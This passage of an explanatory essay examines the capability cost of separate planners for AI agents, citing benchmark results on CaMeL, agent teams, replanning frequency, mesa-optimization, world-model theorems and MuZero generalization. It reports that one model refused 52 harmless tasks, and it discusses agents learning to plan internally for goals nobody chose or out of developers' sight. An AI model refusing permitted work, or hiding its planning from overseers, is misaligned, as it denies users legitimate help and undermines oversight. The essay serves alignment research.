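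Some of the loss may come from the executor instead of the separation. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent can fail by departing from a good plan or by following a plan that doesn't suit the task, and that both failures count the same in a final success rate. Replacing a general-purpose executor with executors built for each type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. A developer who tested a separate planner with only the general-purpose executor would have attributed much of the difference between executors to the planner.

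### When the work divides well

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made a much larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested a single agent and four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. The kind of team closest to a planner with executors has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task, assigns the parts to other agents and checks their results.

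| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

PlanCraft, the crafting benchmark, depends most on taking steps in the right order, and all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse on it than a single agent. Kim and colleagues give the example of crafting a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone on the grid and crafts the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used computing that the single agent spent on reasoning. In financial analysis, by contrast,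 separate agents could study a company's filings, regulatory news and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

These losses are probably larger than a separate planner alone would cause. The orchestrator's team divided up the research and execution as well as the planning, and most of the waste in the diorite example came from the extra workers. A planner with one executor would avoid that waste, though it would still have to pass messages.

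A separate planner can also be essential when the work is parallel. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026), a hierarchy of language models divides a job among several robots. When the researchers gave the whole job to a single model, the success rate fell from about 84% to 25%. They attribute the hierarchy's advantage to its shorter inputs and its ability to plan for several robots at once. The single model was only slightly faster, taking 140 seconds compared with the hierarchy's 173.

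### How often an agent needs to plan

A separate planner reduces capability less if the agent rarely has to consult it. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents need to plan by comparing two conditions. In one, a language model chose one tool call at a time, after reading the result of the last one. In the other, the model wrote the entire sequence of calls in advance and replanned only if a call failed. A model that replans after a failure has the same information as one that goes step by step, but uses it less often.

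The researchers used four models and about 3,000 questions that an agent can answer by querying a database or searching Wikipedia. For most combinations of model and question set, accuracy was about the same. The first row of the table gives a typical result, and the other rows give the largest gap in each direction.

| Model and question set | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, full plan | Input tokens, step by step | Input tokens, full plan |
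|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 91.2% | 90.1% | 97,239 | 21,144 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 57.7% | 74.9% | 55,958 | 16,021 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 61.5% | 51.7% | 33,917 | 23,911 |

Full plans typically needed a third to a half as many tokens as step-by-step planning. Longer and more branching questions were harder for both methods, but step-by-step planning had no general advantage on them or with less error-tolerant tools.

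Gemini 3 Flash did badly when planning one step at a time because it got stuck. On GraphQ, it repeated an identical tool call in 35.8% of the questions, but it never did so when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to reconsider its strategy when it has to write out all the remaining steps to the answer than when it only has to produce the next call.

This result does not extend to the trip. A search that returns a flight landing at one in the morning has not failed, so an agent that replans only after failures would keep its original plan. Database questions rarely contain surprises of this kind, and Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain better for exploratory work. For web tasks, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends planning step by step when the agent has to see how a page has changed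 before it can click safely, and planning in advance for structured work such as publishing through a content-management system.

Planning at regular intervals lies between these two methods. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. An agent should make a new plan when

E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

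where V is the future reward the agent can expect under a plan. The costs on the right are the text it has to generate, the time it spends, and the instability that comes from changing course too often.

To measure the effect, they prompted Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to plan at every step, at various longer intervals, or never. It played 100 games each of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and of a maze-like search in which it saw only nearby connections. In both, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate interval. In the maze, it backtracked most often when it planned at every step, which suggests that it kept abandoning one plan for another.

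Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan always or never. So the researchers trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 recorded games that contained plans at varying intervals, then learned by reinforcement, with a small penalty for each planning token. It made better progress than a model that had the same training without plans, and scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 compared with 0.379) while writing 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't.

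The same model wrote the plans and carried them out, so this isn't direct evidence about separate planners. A further test comes closer because people wrote the plans. The trained agent followed them well enough to collect diamonds, the last goal in the game, which no agent managed by itself. A capable executor can therefore gain from a planner better than itself.

When the researchers raised the penalty on planning tokens, the agent wrote fewer plans but played almost as well. They think it had begun to store the planning in its weights. Penalizing visible planning, like limiting search, may therefore lead an agent to plan in ways its developer can't see.

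### The price of a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL loses much more capability than a planner that replans after failures, because its planner never sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialized agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They used 112 tasks, after removing 29 that no agent could complete. They ran each of five models with and without CaMeL, and left out CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go, so the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance.

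| Models | Average loss in tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All five | 21.6 percentage points |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 percentage points |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | about 27 percentage points |

Most of the failures happened because the plan was fixed before any data came back. Some tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent would have taken that step. In other tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, which the orchestrator's program used without detecting the substitution. The travel program would do the same if the hotel search found nothing for the conference dates and returned results for the following weekend instead.

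The planner also requires a little extra development work. It writes code to process each tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs to know the output format in advance. The researchers had to add the format to every tool's description, which a developer has to do only once for each set of tools.

In their test, each cooperating agent ran its own fixed plan, so an unexpected event could disrupt any of those plans. A single agent might lose less performance. They also designed a stricter version of CaMeL in which an agent that delegates a task can't put outside data into the instructions it gives and has to send the data separately. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

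On a second benchmark of 97 email, banking, chat and travel tasks, the strongest models again lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the loss did not fall steadily as capability rose. Fable 5's results there are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the tasks even though they were harmless.

Better foresight helps more than extra computing, which is unlikely to recover much of this loss because a program with no branch for late arrivals makes the same mistake on every run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate desktop programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet, and found that performance depended mainly on which model did the planning. GPT-5 did best of the nine models tested as planners, completing 12 of 17 tasks, and Grok-4 came second with 10. The ranking is rough because there were only 17 tasks.

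### What happens as models improve

Early work on separate planners reported large gains. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes the Modular Agentic Planner, which divides planning among six copies of a language model with different instructions. One sets an intermediate goal, one proposes moves, one rejects moves that break the rules, one predicts the result of a move, one estimates how many steps remain, and one decides when the goal has been reached. The planner combines the proposals, predictions and estimates in a small tree search.

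A modular planner with GPT-4 in every role solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles as GPT-4 did when asked directly. The planner never made an illegal move in this puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs under strict rules. It also solved every problem in a test of finding the most valuable room in a building. Searching two moves ahead gave the best balance of performance and cost, since searching one move ahead performed worse and searching three cost more without helping much.

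These gains might not last with newer models. The separate modules helped by making GPT-4 use knowledge it already had. Earlier work had found that language models would plan a route between rooms that weren't connected, even though they could recognize the mistake when asked about that step by itself. A newer model that checks its own steps while it reasons gets the same benefit without the modules, and a developer who keeps them still pays for the extra calls and messages. The newer model also makes fewer mistakes for the modules to fix. Kim and colleagues found that agent teams tend to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Their results include exceptions, such as command-line tasks, where the orchestrator hurt performance even though the single agent was well below that level.

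Developers of computer-use agents have also moved away from separate planners. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) introduced Agent S3, which replaced a manager and workers with a single policy that can replan at any point, partly to save time. Weaker models still benefit from this kind of framework. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that adding Agent S3 roughly doubled the success of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 on the easiest level of a computer-use benchmark. But Agent S3 also makes the model check its own work, so the gain may not come entirely from planning.

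The most direct test on a current model is *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm in 20 tasks, with three attempts at each. When the model planned and acted together, it succeeded in 65.0% of attempts and took 13.9 minutes on average. With an extra call that first divided the task into subtasks, it succeeded in 61.7% and took 16.5 minutes. The difference in success is two attempts out of 60, so the separate plan may have done no harm, but it clearly brought no large gain.

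Results were better, however, when the model committed to only a few actions at a time. A later version of the same system let the model send several actions at once, usually about three, without checking the scene in between. Success rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, and the time fell from 14.6 to 10.5 minutes. A typical sequence was to approach an object, grasp it and draw back, which leaves little chance for anything unexpected to happen.

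Other recent results show that plans can still help. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) reports that an agent with hierarchical planning beat a rival web agent by 7.8% and a basic agent by 23.4% on shopping tasks when all three used Claude 3.7. Claude 3.7 is stronger than the model in the paper's main tests, but it dates from early 2025.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, separated the effect of a plan's content from the effect of giving a model more text. In customer-service tasks for an online shop, some agents received a plan written in advance for the task, while others received an equal number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), and most of the gain came on complicated tasks. DeepSeek Flash and Qwen gained the most and Kimi almost nothing, even though Kimi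 started from a similar success rate. A model's overall strength therefore doesn't fully predict whether a plan will help it.

A developer who wants a separate planner for safety needs it only to avoid making the agent much worse, so it matters little for the alignment tax that such planners no longer improve strong models. The trend is favourable, since the strongest models lost half as much performance under CaMeL's fixed plans as the weaker ones did. But a loss of 13 points is still large for a commercial product, and better models may not remove all of it. A planner can add branches for late flights, full hotels and missing data, but not for something that nobody could have known before the agent looked.

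## Why varied training might produce a reusable planner

Supporters of modular planning have a theoretical reason to expect varied training to improve a planner. An agent that practises in one fixed environment can memorize what to do there. Each added environment gives it more to memorize, until it becomes easier to learn one procedure that takes any goal and a world model and returns a plan.

### Memorizing routes or learning to find them

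*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) presents the best-known version of this argument as a warning about mesa-optimizers like the Sokoban agent. In one of its examples, an agent that memorizes the solution to a long maze has to store every turn, while a program that finds a path through any maze can be short.

A general path-finding program takes less space than memorized routes once there are enough mazes. Suppose, for illustration, that the program takes 500 bytes and each maze's route passes 1,000 junctions with two exits each. Memorizing one route then takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Four routes take as much space as the program, and 100 routes take 12,500 bytes. The program also needs a map of each maze, but the agent can get that by looking around. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so the researchers think a single maze could be enough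 to produce a planner if the maze is long and the preference for simplicity is strong.

They also offer a formula. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies or actions still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N environments, each of which needs completely different behaviour. It can spend f(x) of those bits on building a search process that contributes x bits in whatever environment the agent is in, and divide the rest equally among the environments. Each environment then gets

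(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't. To illustrate, suppose P is 1,000 and a search process worth x bits costs x² bits to build:

| Environments | Bits per environment without learned search | Bits per environment with the best split | Part that comes from learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 102.5 | 5 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 30 |
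| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

An agent trained in one environment gains almost nothing from learned search, while an agent trained in a thousand relies on it entirely. But the total per environment falls from 1,000 bits to about 32. With a fixed amount of training, variety makes the agent depend more on planning but doesn't improve its performance in any particular environment.

The researchers call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that every environment requires completely different behaviour. Varied training favours a planner only if no simple rule works in every environment. If an agent can escape from all 1,000 mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, for example, it does not need to learn search.

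Whether a network learns to plan also depends on how it is trained and designed. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and a partly learned search algorithm may not improve performance at all, which would make a complete one hard to reach. A penalty on computing time favours stored responses over search. Learned search is easier with a larger network or a memory that lasts between steps. If developers build in a search procedure such as Monte Carlo tree search, the network gains less from learning its own.

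That would be an advantage of modular planning, but the same paper suggests keeping an AI system's training tasks narrow to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Varied training meant to improve a separate planner could therefore also teach the rest of the system to plan internally, possibly for goals that nobody chose.

### Planning without trying every plan

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a broad range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. The definition leaves open how the process finds the plan. Wentworth disputes the view that search means listing plans and checking each one, which sounds too wasteful for training to favour.

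His main example is a trip to buy groceries. With 12 shops, 40 half-hour slots in the week and 5 routes, there are 2,400 possible plans. A busy person looks at the calendar first, because free time is scarce, then picks a shop near wherever they will be then, and works out the route last. Choosing one at a time takes at most 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 checks. If they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, they choose a slot at the end of the day.

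In constraint relaxation, the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easy problem that remains, and uses the answer to guide its search as it puts back the ones it ignored. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit, then explore the passages that reduce that distance.

In the corridor from the first section, a planner that ignores the lock would go two steps right from C to E. A planner that accounts for the lock must first get the key, which splits the task into two smaller problems: getting from C to A, where the key is, and then from A to E. It can solve both with the same route-finding procedure, without comparing 64 sequences. A procedure that could only find routes to E couldn't find the way to the key. This is why johnswentworth expects training to favour a planner that accepts many goals over one with a single goal built in.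 It is the best argument for reusability in this debate.

He also observes that rules of thumb depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar can start with the time slot when planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for most road trips, whatever the destination. This explains how one planner could serve many goals in a familiar environment. In a new environment, the old rules of thumb may mislead the planner, and it would need a general way to produce new ones, such as constraint relaxation.

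Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a planner must already have some idea of how the problem divides into parts. Lang also suspected that solving even a relaxed problem involves trying options one by one. johnswentworth replied that trial and error works well enough on small problems, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. This reply addresses only Lang's second point. Which constraints to ignore depends on the environment, so an agent may have to learn this again in each new one.

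Some people who expect a general planner to emerge think it will be a fairly simple algorithm that draws on a much more complex world model. Sceptics think good planning consists mostly of combining a huge stock of facts and practised skills. If either group is right, much of an agent's improvement from varied training may come from better knowledge of the world instead of a better planner. Researchers could test this by giving the planner an accurate simulator and checking whether the improvement remains.

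### How an agent's choices reveal a world model

A planner needs a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. The proof holds for any training method and any kind of network.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many situations, where the agent can reach any situation from any other. The agent always knows which situation it is in, the chances of moving between situations never change, and the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as being in situation A eventually and in situation B on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has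 failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose the lock in the corridor sticks. When an agent with the key steps right from D, it gets through 70% of the time, and the door locks again afterwards. The agent has learned how the lock behaves, but a researcher who wants to learn this too can see only the agent's choices.

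The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left first and then get through the door at most r times in ten tries, or step right first and then get through more than r times. The agent can't influence the lock, so its first step shows which result it considers more likely.

| r | Chance of getting through at most r times | Chance of getting through more than r times | Better first step |
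|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when r reaches 7, so the researcher estimates the probability as 0.7 without watching the door. Repeating the procedure for every situation, action and result produces a complete world model. The estimates are less precise if the agent is imperfect. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could still choose right when r is 7, because right is the worse option but is 62% as likely to succeed as left. The estimate would then be 0.8.

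More tries make the estimate more precise. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error at a goal depth of 51 is

√( 0.5 / (50 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.105

and at a depth of 201 it is

√( 0.5 / (200 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.053

Making the goals about four times as deep, from 51 sub-goals to 201, halves the error bound. These depths correspond to 25 and 100 tries, since each try uses two sub-goals and the first step uses one. Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. For example, with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.105 at a depth of 451.

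Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1% of the time, the error bound at a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is slightly more than 1 percentage point, so the extracted model could leave the event out. A reviewer using such a model to check plans for unlikely accidents would need much deeper goals.

The proof does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. An agent that wants to get through the door right now has to know that stepping right is its best chance, but not how good that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at such immediate goals, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. An agent may therefore need practice on long tasks to learn an accurate world model.

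The method was also tested on an agent in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. With more training data, the agent could handle deeper goals and the extracted model became more accurate. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem did not guarantee that the model would be accurate, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the result also holds for agents that choose partly at random. For the same probability and failure rate, the largest possible error becomes 0.189 at depth 51 and 0.079 at depth 201. The failure rate must be below one-half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two options achieves at least half the best possible success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probability.

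Cifuentes also extends the proof to agents that can't fully observe their situation, and points out that, after its first step, such an agent can achieve these goals as well as any other agent by moving at random until it has made enough tries. It has to know the probability and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't have to find a route.

### Why a world model is not yet a planner

An agent could contain an accurate world model without having a planner. For example, it could follow a huge table that lists the best move for every goal after every possible history. This agent would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so a researcher could extract a world model from it, even though it only looks up entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. No real network could store such a table, but that follows from the earlier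 argument about memorizing mazes, not from the proof.

The theorem also covers many goals in only one environment, while supporters of separate planners hope these will also work in new ones. Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A planner that handles any goal in one company's offices might therefore fail in another's.

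The theorem describes what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at many goals. It does not predict what varied training will do, because an agent can train on many goals and still do badly at new ones.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to addressing the question of separate parts. Its proofs require good performance only on average, and one covers tasks that fall into distinct groups, such as questions about doors and questions about weather. If two histories call for opposite answers to a question, and the right answer is clear in each case, the agent's memory must distinguish them. When average performance is nearly perfect, this must be true within every group.

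Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it is weaker than the name suggests, because a single network could remember everything about both doors and weather without a separate part for either. Rare tasks also constrain the agent's memory less. If an agent falls 1% short of the best possible score on average, and the best answers are at least 75% likely to be correct, its memory can confuse such histories on at most 6% of the tests in a group that makes up half of all tasks. For a group that makes up a tenth, the limit is 30%. No amount of training forces an agent to keep track of something that its tasks never test, so the choice of tasks matters as well as their number.

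### Environments whose parts change independently

One theory in biology is that separate parts evolve when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks. The neural networks received an image four pixels wide and two high, which could contain one pattern on the left and another on the right. Every few generations the goal switched between detecting both patterns and detecting at least one. The networks evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs, and only that final part had to change when the goal did. When the goal was fixed, the networks evolved tangled connections instead of separate modules.

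The theory is called modularly varying goals, because the goals change while the sub-problems stay the same. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reduced it to a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which also suggests why changing goals can make evolution much faster. Modules likely help because a network can then adapt to a new goal with fewer changes. If the part that has to change contains a tenth of the network's connections, the other nine-tenths can stay the same.

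For planning, the corresponding parts are the goal and the layout of the environment. Suppose an agent trains on ten layouts and ten goals. If each layout always comes with the same goal, the agent can learn ten fixed combinations without representing goals and layouts separately. If every goal appears in every layout, there are 100 combinations, and representing ten layouts, ten goals and one procedure that connects them takes less capacity than learning each combination separately. A developer who wants a reusable planner should therefore vary goals and environments independently, instead of only adding more environments.

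A planner built as a separate module may not stay separate, either. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, simulated networks that start out modular quickly evolve connections between their modules if the goal stays fixed, because the extra connections improve performance. Training a whole AI system on one product's tasks could similarly create connections between its planner and its other parts.

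The evidence for the theory is mixed. Researchers who tried to repeat the neural-network experiment got non-modular networks with both fixed and changing goals, across all the mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods they used. Their set-up differed from the original in some details, and they did not repeat the experiment with logic circuits. Gene-network simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also alternated between targets, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. The study of bacteria linked more variable habitats to more modular metabolisms, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions that link.

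The replication may have failed because two goals are too few. If evolution switches repeatedly between the same two goals, it can find a tangled network that handles that particular switch well. The researchers proposed drawing from a large set of goals with the same sub-problems and never showing the network the same goal twice. If they are right, a developer would need many combinations of goals and environments, rather than a few that repeat, to get a reusable planner.

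Modules can have other causes. A 2013 experiment used the same image task with a fixed goal but limited the number of connections. This alone produced modular networks, which then adapted faster when the goal changed. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise when a single network has to gain new patterns of activity while preserving old ones. That is closer to how a modern AI model is trained than a goal that changes every few generations, because the model's weights have to serve all its tasks at once.

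### Whether training would find a planner

johnswentworth was partly responding to Ivan Vendrov, who argues that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, doesn't select for internal search. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output, and search uses up resources that could run better rules of thumb. Short programs appeal to human programmers because they are easy to write, but they can be absurdly slow. One very short way to sort a deck of cards is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent has billions of weights to work with and little reason to save space by using a slower method.

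Vendrov found the response partly convincing. General methods for producing rules of thumb, such as constraint relaxation, made him expect internal search more than before. But he still rejected the argument from compactness, arguing that standard training favours small weights rather than short programs. He reasoned that if training found compact solutions, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice its performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that removing even half the weights shows considerable slack, and that small weights and short programs may be mathematically related. Vendrov said his view depended on whether such a relation existed.

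Later evidence weakens his objection. The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone both to plan internally and to gain extra computing time. Language models can now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them far more steps than a single pass through the network allows. He also makes an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, and varied training is an attempt to create such environments.

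Part of the disagreement is over what "search" means. Vendrov uses it for a process that evaluates many candidates, while johnswentworth uses it for any general method of turning goals into plans. A reusable planner only has to be search in johnswentworth's sense. People can supervise explicit search by reading the candidates it considered, but a planner that relies on good rules of thumb may consider very few, so the most efficient planner could be one of the hardest to check.

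### Planning as a social habit

Another objection is that even people don't have a general planner. On this view, long-term planning is a collection of habits that people pick up from one another. A student may apply to universities because everyone at school does, without having worked out the consequences of each option. Learning from results would be difficult, because the reward for a good decision can come years later, when it is hard to tell which action led to it. People instead pass on habits that happened to work, and language models learn them by imitating human writing.

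If this is right, varied training would add habits without producing a shared procedure behind them. A planner might do well in a new industry because someone had already described similar projects, then fail at a problem nobody had written about.

One objection to the social view is that people can also improve without copying anyone. Someone alone with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game. Defenders accept this but say it works only when feedback comes quickly. Another objection is that some habits are general, such as checking one's reasoning for mistakes or working backwards from a deadline, and a small set of them might amount to a planner. johnswentworth gives the example of a colleague who had to build a prototype office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set moderation rules for a website. The colleague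 did most of these jobs only once and still did them decently. He may have had habits that fitted each job, but he still had to choose and combine them.

The social view would also change the case for restricting planning. If planning is mostly behaviour that models learn from text, it is more likely to appear in their written reasoning, where people can read it and give feedback. A network is also less likely to develop a hidden planner that nobody trained it to have. Further training could change this, because an agent with enough practice and quick feedback can improve on the habits it copied.

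## Tests in games and simulated worlds

The closest test of the claim about varied training is in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained MuZero, the DeepMind program that searches with a learned world model, on different numbers of game levels and scored it on levels it had never seen. They also built a matched agent that doesn't plan.

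### MuZero on generated game levels

The games come from Procgen, a collection of 16 arcade-style games that can generate any number of levels. Levels of the same game share rules and a source of reward but differ in map, terrain and background. MuZero trained on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels of each game, for 30 million frames in each case. The scores below are averaged over the games, with 1 as the maximum and 0 as the nominal minimum.

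| Training levels | MuZero on its training levels | MuZero on new levels | MuZero on new levels, with richer world-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.09–0.13 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.40–0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80–0.93 |

MuZero played its training levels about equally well regardless of how many there were. With more training levels, its score on new levels rose from almost nothing to nearly its score on the training levels. The scores for 10 and 100 training levels come from one run each, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

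The rise has three possible explanations. The agent's planner may now choose better from the same predictions, its world model may predict more accurately, or its training may have covered the test cases more densely, so that almost any new level resembles one it has practised. In the corridor, a better planner would go for the key before the door, a better world model would predict when the lock sticks, and an agent with denser coverage would already have practised in a nearly identical corridor. Denser coverage would support modular planning the least, because a planner that works only close to its training examples isn't very reusable.

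The last column of the table concerns the world model. Anand and colleagues added one of three tasks to MuZero's usual training in predicting rewards, values and good moves: redrawing the screen, picking out which later frame follows from the current one, or predicting the network's later internal state. These tasks raised the score on new levels by at most 0.06 when MuZero trained on ten levels, and by 0.11 to 0.18 when it trained on 100. Better training of the world model therefore helped more when the training levels were more varied.

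To isolate the effect of planning, Anand and colleagues compared MuZero with an agent that shares its code base, network design and method of replaying past experience, but learns the value of each action directly and never searches. They also tested a version of this agent that trained a five-step world model without using it to plan.

| Agent, after training on 500 levels | Training levels | New levels |
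|---|---|---|
| No planning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| No planning, but trains a world model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| No planning, but trains a world model and redraws the screen | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero, and redraws the screen | 0.75 | 0.57 |

MuZero scores 0.14 higher than the plain agent on new levels. Training a world model without using it to plan accounts for 0.09 of that lead, probably because learning to predict gives the network a better internal description of the game. Planning accounts for the other 0.05, but for only 0.03 when both agents also redraw the screen.

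Planning didn't help the agent transfer its skill to new levels, either. MuZero kept 69% of its training-level score on new levels, and the plain agent kept 71%. The two agents that redrew the screen kept 76% and 82%. Planning raised scores on both training and new levels, while a better world model reduced the drop between them. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search helps MuZero mainly by improving what it learns.

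Results were worst in the games that depend most on finding a route. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in Heist, the player collects keys to open locks, much as in the corridor. After training on 500 levels of Maze, MuZero scored 0.58 on those levels but −0.25 on new ones, below even the nominal minimum, so it had not learned a general method of solving mazes. In Heist, it scored 0.13 on the training levels and −0.17 on new ones. None of the three extra exercises brought its score on new levels above zero in either game.

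Planning with a poor world model can also lower an agent's score. In the game Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, compared with 0.69 for the agent that never plans. Redrawing the screen raised MuZero's score to 0.57, which suggests that errors in its predictions had been misleading the search.

These results support part of the second claim, because an agent with a planner got much better at new layouts as its training became more varied. But Anand and colleagues report results for the agent without planning only at 500 levels, so we can't tell from their data whether the gap between the two agents, and with it the alignment tax, shrinks with more levels.

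### New goals for a robot arm

Procgen tests only procedural generalization. Anand and colleagues tested task generalization with Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. The agents trained on 10 or 45 of these tasks for 50 million frames and then attempted tasks with new reward functions. The last column shows their success after another 10 million frames of training on the new tasks.

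| Training tasks | Agent | Training tasks solved | New tasks solved immediately | New tasks solved after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | No planning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | No planning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

Planning helped, but even the agent that planned failed at most new tasks. Training on more tasks didn't raise MuZero's success rate, and its lead over the agent without planning fell from about 20 percentage points to 7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the two task sets hold out different tasks for the final test, and an agent with 45 training tasks got less than a quarter as much practice on each as one trained on the smaller set. Redrawing the screen, which had helped a lot in Procgen, made little difference here.

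MuZero's design explains much of the contrast. The agent's predictions about what brings reward still apply in a new Procgen level, so the search still favors the right outcomes. When the robot arm gets a new task, those predictions still describe the old tasks, so the same search ranks possible futures by the old tasks' rewards. The world model may also be wrong, because it learned from data the agent collected while pursuing the old tasks and only had to represent what mattered for them.

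MuZero also isn't given the new goal and has to infer it from the rewards it receives. Anand and colleagues suspect that this may limit its performance more than the world model does. A modular planner would be given its goal from outside, so it would avoid this difficulty. The poor results in Meta-World are therefore weaker evidence against modular planning than they appear, but they do show that training on 45 tasks isn't enough to make MuZero's kind of planner reusable.

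When only the position of the goal changed, planning had almost no room to help. On three Meta-World tasks in which the arm had to reach a new position, or push or place an object there, MuZero succeeded every time and the agent without planning succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

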